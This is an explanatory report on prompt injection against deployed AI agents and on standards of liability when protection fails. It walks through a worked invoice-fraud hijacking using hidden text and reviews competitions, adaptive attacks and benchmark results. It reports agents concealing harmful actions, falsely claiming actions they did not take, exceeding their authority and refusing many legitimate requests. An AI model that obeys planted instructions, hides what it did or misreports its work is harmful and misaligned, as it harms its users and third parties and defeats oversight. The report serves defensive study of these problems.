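# Whether deployed AI agents are adequately protected against manipulation, and who is responsible when protection fails

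## How AI agents are manipulated through the material they read

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read outside material and take actions such as sending an email or paying a bill. The term has no settled definition, but the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, uses it in much the same sense in its issue brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. Companies now use agents to browse the web, write software and handle correspondence.

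An agent has to read to do its work, and strangers write much of what it reads. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or a file, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. An agent that has carried out such an instruction is called a hijacked agent. Whether companies protect agents well enough, and who should pay when they do not, depends a good deal on how the attack works.

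### One hijacking, step by step

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that agents run. The software around the model keeps a running text called the context. It starts with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that built the agent, followed by the user's task. The model reads the whole context and produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a short structured request such as "fetch new emails". If it produces a tool call, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, which the model then reads again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer.

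Take a small firm whose bookkeeping agent reads supplier emails and pays invoices.

1. On Friday the office manager tells the agent to pay the invoices that came in during the week.
2. The model produces a tool call, and the software fetches the week's emails with their attachments.
3. One attachment is a $40,000 invoice that looks like any other from a regular supplier. It also contains a line of white type on a white background. A person cannot see the line, but the software extracts it with the rest of the text. It directs the payment to a different bank account.
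4. The model now reads a context in which the manager's request and the thief's line sit a few hundred words apart. It produces a payment call with the right amount, the right invoice number and the thief's account. The payment tool receives a well-formed order from an authorised customer and pays.
5. The agent reports that it has paid all of the week's invoices. The manager sees nothing odd, and the firm discovers the loss weeks later, when the supplier asks for its money.

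In a variant, the hidden line makes the agent email a customer's personal data to a stranger. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), distinguishes the user task, set here by the manager, from the injection task, set here by the thief. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the injection task, though it may well complete the user task too.

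In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker need not use the system and can instead leave text where a language model will later retrieve it. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the model. In the paper's tests on Microsoft's Bing Chat, text that was invisible to a web page's reader steered the assistant in the browser's sidebar. The paper also described an email assistant that reads a planted message, looks up personal data and mails it out, and it listed fraud and self-spreading emails among the threats. It noted that the attack takes less technical skill and money than earlier attacks on machine learning systems, and that injected text can make a model give a false summary. The reassuring report in step 5 can therefore be part of the attack.

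### The parties

The developer trains the model. The vendor builds it into an agent product and sells it, and one company may do both. The deployer is the small firm, which put the agent to work and gave it access to the inbox and customer records and the power to make payments. The user is the office manager, and the attacker is whoever wrote the hidden line.

An injured third party is someone who is harmed by the agent and has no contract with its vendor or deployer. The customer in the variant nearly fits this definition. He bought something from the firm, but he has no contract with the vendor and may never have heard of the agent. If his file also names his employees or family, they are third parties in the full sense.

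The Frontier Model Forum also counts tool suppliers and the websites that agents visit among the parties that share responsibility for security. It notes that the possible damage grows with the permissions the user has granted. This division of responsibility covers who can act on the risk but leaves open who pays for the damage. The bookkeeping case has no obvious culprit who could be held to account, because the email service and the payment tool both worked as their makers intended. Choi and colleagues likewise assume in their study that the agent, tools and services are all honest and that the attacker controls only some of the content.

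### Neighbouring problems

Prompt injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its rules. In an injection, a third party misleads the AI, as OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* explains. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text, finds in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers who take it to mean jailbreaking dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model company. *Prompt Injection*, a law-firm commentary (Millendorf, 2026), defines the attack as using prompts to get an AI to do what it should not, which also covers jailbreaking. That definition is poorly suited to questions of fault, because a user who jailbreaks a model is the wrongdoer, while a user whose agent is injected is a victim.

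Ordinary software flaws are also mistakes in the code that a patch can remove once someone finds them, whereas the hijacked bookkeeping agent may contain no faulty line to patch. The agent's behaviour varies from run to run, and as CAISI points out, an attacker who can easily retry is more likely to succeed eventually.

Agents can also do harm when no attacker is involved. If the bookkeeping agent was told to clear the backlog and paid an invoice that the firm was disputing, the firm might lose as much money as it would in an attack.

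### Why models do not reliably separate instructions from data

David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, starts with SQL injection, an older problem. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. If a carelessly written website inserts a visitor's text directly into a query, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

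The remedy for SQL injection works because a database distinguishes commands from values. A language model doesn't make this distinction. It takes in one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have an equally complete remedy. He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. He says designers should then reduce the likelihood and the damage of an attack. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model.

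Developers use special markers in the context to show which text came from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to obey the user and treat tool results only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested what these markers do inside the model. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity, using identical passages wrapped in each marker so that the classifiers could learn only the marker. They then wrapped ordinary user messages in the marker for tool results, the same marker that surrounds a planted instruction. In the four models they examined, the classifiers still assigned a probability of 76 to 88% that the messages were user text.

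The confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the attack worked 2% of the time when the planted command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. In a separate experiment, Ye and his co-authors forged text in the style of a model's own reasoning. When they reworded it to remove that style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. So the style of a text largely determines how these models treat it. The internal measurements cover models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

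The weakness may not be permanent. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), Zverev and colleagues found that none of nine models had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data, and that neither better prompts nor further training produced reliable separation without making the models less useful. *ASIDE* (2025) tries to build in such a mechanism by rotating the numerical representation of every data token, so that the same word enters the model differently depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. Models with this change scored better on separation even without special safety training. David C's "inherently" is therefore best read as describing current designs, though a better score still falls far short of the guarantee that a parameterised query gives.

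Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack, because planted text need not contain an instruction. Choi and colleagues tested attacks that forge facts instead. In their email example, the model mistakes part of a stranger's message for a second message from a trusted sender. The agent continues the user's task but uses the attacker's data. Defences that kept the success rate of planted instructions below 1% let through up to half of these forgeries. The researchers propose a finer separation between facts the tool guarantees, such as the sender's address, and content that anyone could have written.

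### Injection as a problem of judgement

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, May 2026) goes further and argues that the search for a boundary between instructions and data misses much of the problem. Abdelnabi also co-wrote the 2023 paper that introduced the attack. In the 2026 paper's example, an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it, and the important question is whether that is true. Suppose a supplier writes to the bookkeeping firm that it has changed banks and that the firm's director knows. Suppliers do change banks, so an agent that ignores all such messages will pay into closed accounts, but if it believes them all it will pay thieves.

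To organise such cases, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. On this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Each norm specifies the sender, the receiver, the person the information concerns, the type of information, and the conditions that authorise the flow. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply this scheme to actions. An attacker can supply a false value for one of the five parameters, chosen so that the action would be appropriate if the value were true. The attacker can also influence what the agent judges legitimate, for instance by stressing the harm that a delay would do.

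The paper's test used 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version asserted that the assistant already had authority to reply. Two injection detectors from Meta scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The detectors saw only the email and not the user's instructions, so they lacked half of the information the judgement requires, which is the paper's point. In a further test, an attacking model revised its emails in response to feedback and got an assistant to send an unauthorised message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, against 0.67% for unrevised emails. The 96.7% figure should be discounted somewhat, because the assistant's standing instructions told it to act without asking the user, and any email it sent counted as a successful attack, however harmless the email was.

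In a smaller experiment with no attacker, a colleague's email asked the agent to do one thing it was authorised to do and one it was not. The agent carried out the unauthorised request in 65% of scenarios with GPT-5.2, 34% with GPT-5.4 and 6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the instructions stated the limit outright, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two, so a deployer's wording evidently affects how often agents exceed their authority.

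Suppose two situations look identical to an agent after it has checked everything it can. In one, the payment would go to an honest supplier, and in the other, to a thief who has faked the same evidence. Because the evidence is the same, the agent pays with the same probability, *p*, in both. It therefore has a probability *p* of paying the thief and 1 − *p* of refusing the honest supplier. These error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. Greater intelligence does not help, because nothing in the evidence distinguishes the two situations.

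The argument depends on the premise that such pairs exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that they have not proved this for every deployment, and that more verification can distinguish the two cases in a pair. Here, a phone call to the supplier on a number the firm already had would do so. They expect the ambiguity to grow as agents become more autonomous, which is plausible but is a forecast. It does follow that the model alone cannot provide a complete fix when the deciding fact is missing from the information available to the model. Somebody has to provide evidence that the attacker cannot forge, or decide how many honest invoices to delay for each fraudulent one stopped.

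OpenAI reports in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the trickery con artists use on employees, and that detecting them is as hard as detecting a lie. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker whose employer caps refunds because some customers will deceive her. In December 2025, the technology news site The Decoder had objected to OpenAI's comparison with scams. An analogy that Millendorf reproduces suggests one reason to object, which is that a drive-through worker would not hand over the cash drawer because a driver slipped the request into a burger order. Both views are probably right about different attacks. A competent bookkeeper would not obey a stray command in an invoice, but a well-forged change of bank details might fool her too.

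### Private data, untrusted content and an outward channel

The harm a hijacking does depends on what the agent can reach. Willison singles out three conditions: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent that meets all three can read a stranger's instruction, collect the data and send it away. If any one is missing, this kind of theft fails. The bookkeeping agent in the variant meets all three, since it holds customer records, opens mail from anyone and can send mail itself. Outward channels are easy to overlook, since even loading an image from a website can be enough to send data out.

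The $40,000 payment fits this scheme less well, because the thief needs no private data, only an agent that reads his invoice and can move money. OpenAI's broader terms, source and sink, cover both cases. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. David C's rule of thumb for judging the stakes is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

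Users can create the dangerous combination themselves by connecting tools from different suppliers, and Willison warns that vendors can then do nothing to protect them. For example, a vendor might sell the firm an agent that only reads invoices and drafts payments for approval. If the firm then connects its customer database and another company's email tool, the agent could leak customer data, even though no single supplier sold the firm that combination.

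## What would count as adequate protection

Thieves sometimes rob careful firms, so the $40,000 theft alone does not show that the bookkeeping agent was badly protected. Judging the protection inadequate requires a standard, and there are at least five. The standard could be that no attack succeeds, that the agent is no easier to deceive than a competent employee, that its protection matches industry custom, that every precaution costing less than the loss it prevents is in place, or that the remaining risk is acceptable given the agent's permissions. The same firm can meet some of these standards and fail others.

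### No attack succeeds

By this standard, the theft alone shows that the agent failed. Database software can meet the standard against SQL injection, but agents built on current models have no equivalent remedy. An agent that brings successful attacks close to zero may do so by refusing to do its work.

In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a con artist against agents with simulated bank accounts, contacts and messaging apps. With extra safety instructions, an agent running GPT-5.4 gave up money or credentials in only 0.6% of the Chinese-language tasks. But the same agent refused 55% of legitimate requests in a separate test. When the con artist also injected commands into the conversation, the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 45%.

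A perfect score also covers only the attacks tested. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested six email agents on a sample of phishing emails from public collections, and all six caught every one. The researchers then tuned an email generator to fool each agent. Four agents were much easier to fool with the tuned emails, while the results for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed comparatively little.

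Zero is still a sensible target for particular outcomes. An agent with no payment tool cannot send $40,000 to anyone, whatever it reads. But the same target would in effect ban any agent whose job is to pay invoices that arrive by email.

### No easier to deceive than a competent employee

Businesses already accept that con artists sometimes fool their staff. If a firm would forgive a careful bookkeeper for paying a well-forged invoice, there seems little reason to hold software to a higher standard. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in white text on an invoice clearly fails the bookkeeper's standard. A forged change of bank details is harder to judge, because that requires knowing how often people and agents fall for the same trick.

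Few studies have put people and agents through the same test. The closest ones use dark patterns, web designs meant to mislead, such as a pre-ticked box for premium delivery. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) found that these designs worked on people in 31% of the tasks built for the study and on agents in 60 to 79%, depending on the agent. The researchers had used an agent's attempts at the tasks to make the designs harder to resist, which biases the comparison against agents. That bias can't explain the whole gap, because on 100 real web pages the figures were 33% for people and 55 to 71% for agents.

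*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) found much less difference between people and agents. The researchers inserted misleading designs into 55 live consumer websites and tested 29 people and five agents. Both groups fell for pre-selected options, trick wording and hidden information more than half the time, and both avoided cruder designs, such as fake reviews, more than 85% of the time. The two studies used different designs and different agents, and either could explain the disagreement. Both tested models from 2025 or earlier, and neither involved a forged invoice or planted instructions.

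*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) cites simulations in which roughly 9 to 20% of people fell for phishing emails, and reports that email agents can fail more than 97% of the time. The 97% figure comes from standing instructions that the study optimised to make the agent fail, so this compares ordinary people with a deliberately weakened agent.

Comparing agents fairly with people is difficult. Reviewers of *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) objected that without a human baseline, nobody could say how worrying its results were. The researchers agreed, but replied that they would need a representative pool of participants and a way to deceive them without making them suspicious. Even that baseline would measure the general public rather than the competent bookkeeper the standard refers to.

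A competent bookkeeper's conduct can stand in for the missing baseline. When a supplier writes that it has changed banks, she calls the supplier on a number she already has. He and colleagues measured this kind of checking by counting how many of the con artist's checkable claims each agent checked with its tools. The 11 models checked about 14.5% on average, and none checked as many as a third. GPT-6 had the lowest attack success rate under the basic instructions, 16.9% in Chinese, but it checked only 13.8% of claims, so it seems to have resisted through general caution. Most models also carried out legitimate requests without checking them first.

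Some agents have no reliable way to check what they are told. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), two agents received an email claiming that their owner's account had been compromised. Both dismissed it as a trick without seriously considering that it might be true. They could confirm someone's identity only through the same platforms that might have been compromised, whereas a bookkeeper in the same office could have asked the owner in person.

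Even an agent that matched a competent employee in every such test could be more dangerous than the employee, because thousands of firms may run the same agent. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a bookkeeper with a one in ten chance of falling for a certain forgery. A thief who sends it to all of them collects about 100 payments. If the firms all run the same agent instead, the thief can buy a copy, try forgeries on it until one nearly always works, and then send that one to every firm. He may collect close to 1,000 payments, even though the agent did as well as a person in ordinary testing.

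In *AgentPhishing*, Tan and colleagues compared emails that had fooled agents with those that had not, derived a single recipe for writing new ones, and tried it on nine other agents without tuning it to any of them. Four of the nine caught fewer than 10% of the resulting phishing emails and went along with more than 45% of them. The study scored chosen actions and draft replies, not completed thefts. Copies of one agent should be more alike than those nine were, and so more likely to share a weakness. However, a vendor that finds the weakness can update every copy much faster than anyone could retrain 1,000 bookkeepers.

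An employer can also question and discipline a bookkeeper after a loss, and knowing this gives her a reason to take care. If the deployer keeps logs, an agent may leave a fuller record than a person's memory, but its own account of events is unreliable. Across the 160 Chinese-language tasks in *SEA*, Claude Opus 4.6 claimed 195 times to have done things it had not done. In one such claim, an agent reported calling the police when it had called nobody. Disciplining an agent deters nothing, so any deterrent has to work on the vendor or the deployer. The employee standard is therefore best treated as a minimum, because an agent that makes the same mistakes as an employee needs tighter limits than the employee does.

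### Protection that matches industry custom

Custom is the easiest standard to apply where a custom exists, because it only requires checking what comparable firms do. Its weakness is that careless firms would meet the standard if the whole industry were careless.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, an American federal appeals court, held two tugs liable for the loss of two coal barges in a gale because the tugs had no working radio receivers. The Hooper and the Montrose were towing barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when the two sank off New Jersey. An evening radio forecast had warned of strong winds. With working receivers, the tugs could have sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, as several other tows did after hearing an earlier report. The only sets on board belonged to the crews and were out of order. The court remarked that "a whole calling may have unduly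 lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must in the end decide what care requires.

That remark went further than the case needed. The court found "no custom at all" on radios, since one company supplied receivers and the rest relied on their crews, so there was no settled custom of sailing without them to condemn. It reasoned more narrowly that when some operators have thought a device necessary, a court may conclude that they were right and the others too slack. It also noted that an adequate receiver cost little and was reasonably reliable.

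Agent security today is much like coastal towing in 1928. The Frontier Model Forum calls the practices in its brief "emerging" and credits many of them only to "some developers". It also says that many agent security problems have no standardised benchmark. Its suggestions include accepting email only from trusted senders, sending only to approved recipients, and asking a person to confirm high-stakes or irreversible actions. The bookkeeping firm did none of these, but it would be hard to say it broke with custom when the industry's own association describes the practices as still taking shape.

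The narrower reasoning in the tug case counts more strongly against the firm. Some operators require confirmation, and a phone call to the supplier is cheap and fairly reliable, much as the radio was. The same reasoning would be weaker for a filter said to detect planted instructions, if adaptive attackers can get past it. Custom is useful evidence of which precautions are practical, but it cannot show that they are enough.

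### Every precaution that costs less than the loss it prevents

Fifteen years later the same court, the Second Circuit, gave a more general test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). The barge Anna C had broken loose in New York harbour after two men from a tug readjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat if anyone had known it was leaking, but the attendant who should have been on board had been away for 21 hours.

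Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on three things: the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the size *L* of the resulting injury, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is at fault for leaving out a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

The probability changes with circumstances, and is higher in a storm or a crowded harbour. Hand held that the Anna C should have had someone aboard during working hours, so her owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. He left open whether someone also had to be aboard at night, when custom might settle the question. The owner was itself a victim of the tug crew's carelessness, and the bookkeeping firm is in a similar position after the invoice theft.

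To apply the formula to the firm, suppose its agent makes 300 payments a year to accounts it has not paid before. Confirming each payment takes the office manager 2 minutes, and her time costs $0.75 a minute.

- The burden *B* is 300 × 2 × $0.75 = $450 a year.
- If the yearly chance of losing $40,000 is 2%, the expected loss is $800, and confirmation is due.
- If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $400, and confirmation is not due.

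Asking for confirmation is worthwhile only if the yearly probability of theft is above 1.125%, assuming that confirmation stops every theft. If it stops only a share *e* of thefts, the comparison becomes *B* < *e* × *P* × *L*. At a yearly probability of 2%, the office manager would then have to catch at least 57% of thefts for the effort to be worthwhile. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users may click through such requests without reading them, which would lower *e*.

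Nobody has measured *P* well. Security tests estimate the chance that one attempt succeeds, but *P* also depends on how many attempts the firm receives. Suppose each forged invoice has a 0.5% chance of getting through, independently of the others. With two a year, *P* is about 1%, and with three it is about 1.5%, so the firm's duty would depend on whether it happened to receive a third.

The success rate of a single attempt isn't a fixed number either. When CAISI tried five attack tasks 25 times each on a model from late 2024, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had independently had a 57% chance of success, almost all the attacks would have succeeded at least once. The tasks differed greatly in difficulty, and also in the harm they would do, so a firm cannot simply put their average success rate into the formula. A deployer can at least check whether its result holds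 for every plausible value of *P*. The result here does not, which is a reason to look for a cheaper precaution, such as confirming only large payments.

The deeper objection, which the law professor Richard Wright makes in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* (2003), is that the formula ignores who bears the risk and who benefits. He argues that people generally think it unjust to put others at substantial risk for one's own gain, even when the gain exceeds the expected loss. This objection has little force in the $40,000 example, where the firm both pays for the confirmation and suffers the theft. It has much more force in the variant where the agent emails out a customer's data, because the firm saves $450 while the customer bears the risk. Even without considering fairness, *L* has to include the customer's loss, which the firm has little reason to count.

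Wright also disputes that courts decide negligence cases this way. He counts eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned the test and finds none in which Hand used it to settle the question of negligence. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand put no figure on any of the three variables. Richard Posner, a judge and legal economist, maintained that courts had long applied the formula implicitly before Hand stated it. Either way, the formula is still a useful check on a security budget.

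### A remaining risk that is acceptable given the agent's permissions

A firm can take every precaution that pays for itself and still be left with a risk it should not run. If a firm with $30,000 in the bank has a 1% chance of losing $40,000, its expected loss is only $400, but it has a 1% chance of insolvency. Under this last standard, the firm considers what the agent is able to do and whether it could bear the worst result. If it could not, it should reduce the agent's permissions or not use an agent for the job, as the NCSC article on prompt injection also advises.

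For the bookkeeping agent, the firm might limit payments to new accounts to $2,000 a month unless the office manager approves more. The limit should apply to the running total. He and colleagues found that con artists often began with a trivial sum and worked upwards, because the agents judged each request separately. A theft within the limit would cost the firm at most $2,000 a month. At a 2% yearly chance of one such loss, the expected cost is $40 a year, so spending $450 to confirm the small payments as well would no longer make sense.

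"Acceptable" is undefined, so someone still has to decide what it means. A deployer that wants the agent badly enough can call almost any risk acceptable, and a vendor can blame any loss on excessive permissions. The Hand formula can already count not using the agent as a precaution, whose burden is the benefit the firm gives up, so a defender of the formula might call the standard redundant. But the formula would let a large enough benefit to the firm justify any risk to its customers, whereas a fixed ceiling on the risk would not.

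The office manager can reasonably accept a risk to the firm's own money if its owners have given her that authority. The customers whose records the agent can open have not agreed to any risk, and most of them could not judge it if the firm asked. The invoice agent does not need those records to do its job, so the firm can spare customers the risk by removing the agent's access.

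## How often attacks succeed against current models

In late 2025, contestants in a large public competition hijacked all 13 of the models they attacked, although attacks on the most resistant model succeeded only about once in 200 attempts. Models released since do much better on most tests. It is harder to say how much safer this makes the bookkeeping firm, because a measured success rate of 0.2%, or even zero, depends heavily on how the testers attacked and what they counted as a success.

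### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a three-week indirect prompt injection competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 succeeded.

Each scenario opened partway through an ordinary job. In one, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant wrote the text of a marketing email in the inbox. The participant tried to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. Other scenarios involved coding agents that read planted text in a software project, or agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking.

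In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action, which a program checked, and its final message hid what had happened, which a language model graded. The other nine scenarios used only one of the two checks. Dziemian and colleagues added the concealment condition because users tend to read only the final message, not a long log of tool calls.

The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants abandoned many of these attempts without submitting them for judging. About 13% of the attempts they submitted succeeded.

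The models look more vulnerable when results are counted by scenario instead of by attempt. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. (The reported rates leave out four scenarios from a trial round.) For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so persistence helped even against the strongest. The prize money works out at about $4.60 per successful attack, which is very little next to a $40,000 invoice. That figure isn't a market price, since some participants presumably had other reasons to enter.

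More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. The correlation between a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge and the success rate of attacks on it was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had similar scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model family and its training matter more than capability. If so, resistance depends at least partly on how much effort a developer puts into it.

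### Whether these rates are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, meaning the agent's work between one user message and its reply. Their participants knew more than a real attacker usually does. They could read the whole conversation up to the attack and see which tools the agent had already used, and they knew the exact action to aim for. A thief writing to the bookkeeping firm would have to find out or guess which agent the firm runs and how the agent's payment tool works.

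This is a fair reason to expect lower success rates from attackers who know less. But a looser definition of success, or better attackers, would raise the rates.

An attack counted as successful only if the agent also concealed the harmful action. If the bookkeeping agent had paid the thief but mentioned the changed account number in its report, the judges would have counted the attack as a failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5% attack success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed the action in 23.7% of such cases, so its 0.5% attack success rate implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Concealed attacks are worse because a manager who reads an honest report may be able to recall the payment, but the money has left the account either way.

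Success rates depend on who is attacking, and people are no longer the strongest attackers available. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models by sending an attack, observing the response and revising. OpenAI rebuilt the competition's scenarios internally and compared the model's attacks on GPT-5.1 with those of human participants. GPT-Red succeeded at least once in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself, so an ordinary thief can't use it, but the gap shows that the human contestants missed many attacks that would have worked.

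An attacker can also sometimes make up for missing knowledge by practising. OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that managed a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, then used the finished attack on the real machine. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth over $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. The thief in the earlier example of 1,000 firms could likewise practise on a purchased copy of their agent.

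The competition's success rates are also hard to generalise for two other reasons. Participants had only one turn, so they could not build trust over several messages. And most of the models ran with "thinking" switched off, so they answered without first writing out their reasoning. The organisers did this to be fair to models without the feature. Thinking seems to have made Kimi K2 slightly more resistant. When the researchers replayed successful attacks, 30% worked against the version with thinking and 35% against the version without it. In Anthropic's later tests, thinking sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

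### Why fixed sets of attacks mislead

Recording successful attacks and replaying them against each new model is much cheaper than holding another competition, but a recorded set cannot include attacks that people would write after seeing the new defence.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but those tests used attacks written without knowledge of the defence. The researchers instead used adaptive attacks, which are revised in light of how the system responds. For each defence, they generated candidate attacks, scored how close each came to working, and revised the best ones. More than 90% of the resulting attacks succeeded against most of the defences.

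The result of a replay test depends a great deal on which models the attacks originally beat. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the Gray Swan data against all the models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an easily hijacked model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 would therefore have had a perfect score on a benchmark built only from those attacks, although people had broken it in a third of the scenarios. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time.

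Fixed sets of known attacks also become less informative as developers improve their models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, drops an older Gray Swan benchmark because several generations of Claude had reached or nearly reached the top score. OpenAI has dropped two of its own injection tests for the same reason. Neither company concludes that the problem is solved, and Anthropic, citing Nasr and colleagues, warns that fixed sets can give a false sense of security.

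### Results on the shared benchmark in 2026

Anthropic replaced the retired test with a newer benchmark that Gray Swan built with several developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. The harms in its 28 scenarios include stolen data, deleted data and unintended payments. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks that Gray Swan collected through another competition and that worked well across different models. The results below come from Anthropic's July 2026 tests.

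| Model | Developer | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

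Anthropic also tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro but says the result isn't directly comparable. The attacks came from a competition in which participants had attacked that model, so the set probably includes many known to work on it.

Anthropic's own models take the top four places in the table it published, which is a reason for some suspicion. In its favour, Anthropic ran the Claude models without extra safeguards and the other companies' models through their public services, where safeguards may have been active. However, after the earlier competition Gray Swan gave each participating developer the full record of attacks on its own models, and practice on similar attacks may explain part of the improvement. The 2.0% also measures only how Opus 5 handles a fixed set of attacks written before its release. Nobody in this test revised an attack after seeing Opus 5 resist it.

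The figures for one attempt and for 15 attempts are worth comparing. A single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If every attempt had independently had that chance, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁵ ≈ 3.0%.

The reported figure is 2.0%, and rounding in the 0.2% cannot explain the difference. The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others, which also explains CAISI's results with repeated attempts. Suppose a benchmark has 30 scenarios, and attacks succeed 6% of the time in one and never in the other 29. The average success rate for a single attempt is 6% ÷ 30 = 0.2%. With 15 attempts, the chance of at least one success in the weak scenario is about 60%, so the average over all 30 is 2.0%. Both averages match Anthropic's figures, although the real differences between scenarios are unlikely to be so extreme.

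An older result shows the effect more strongly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. If each attempt had succeeded independently at that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would have been over 99%, but the actual figure was 63%.

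The average success rate may not match any deployer's actual risk. In the invented benchmark, 29 of the 30 firms are safe from these attacks, while the other will probably lose its money within 15 tries. The bookkeeping firm needs to know which group it is in, and it can't tell from an average of 0.2%.

### GPT-6 Astra and the problem of comparing tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a later version of the shared benchmark, with 1,810 attacks collected up to April 2026. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

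Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% aren't directly comparable because they come from different sets of attacks. The later set, in OpenAI's card, seems to be harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% on it and 20.0% on the earlier set in Anthropic's card. Comparing each model with Sol roughly adjusts for this. Opus 5 had a tenth of Sol's rate on the earlier set, and Astra had a little under a third of it on the later one. This still suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant, especially since OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on and Anthropic tested Opus 5 without them. But ratios from different sets of attacks are weak evidence and don't support a precise ranking.

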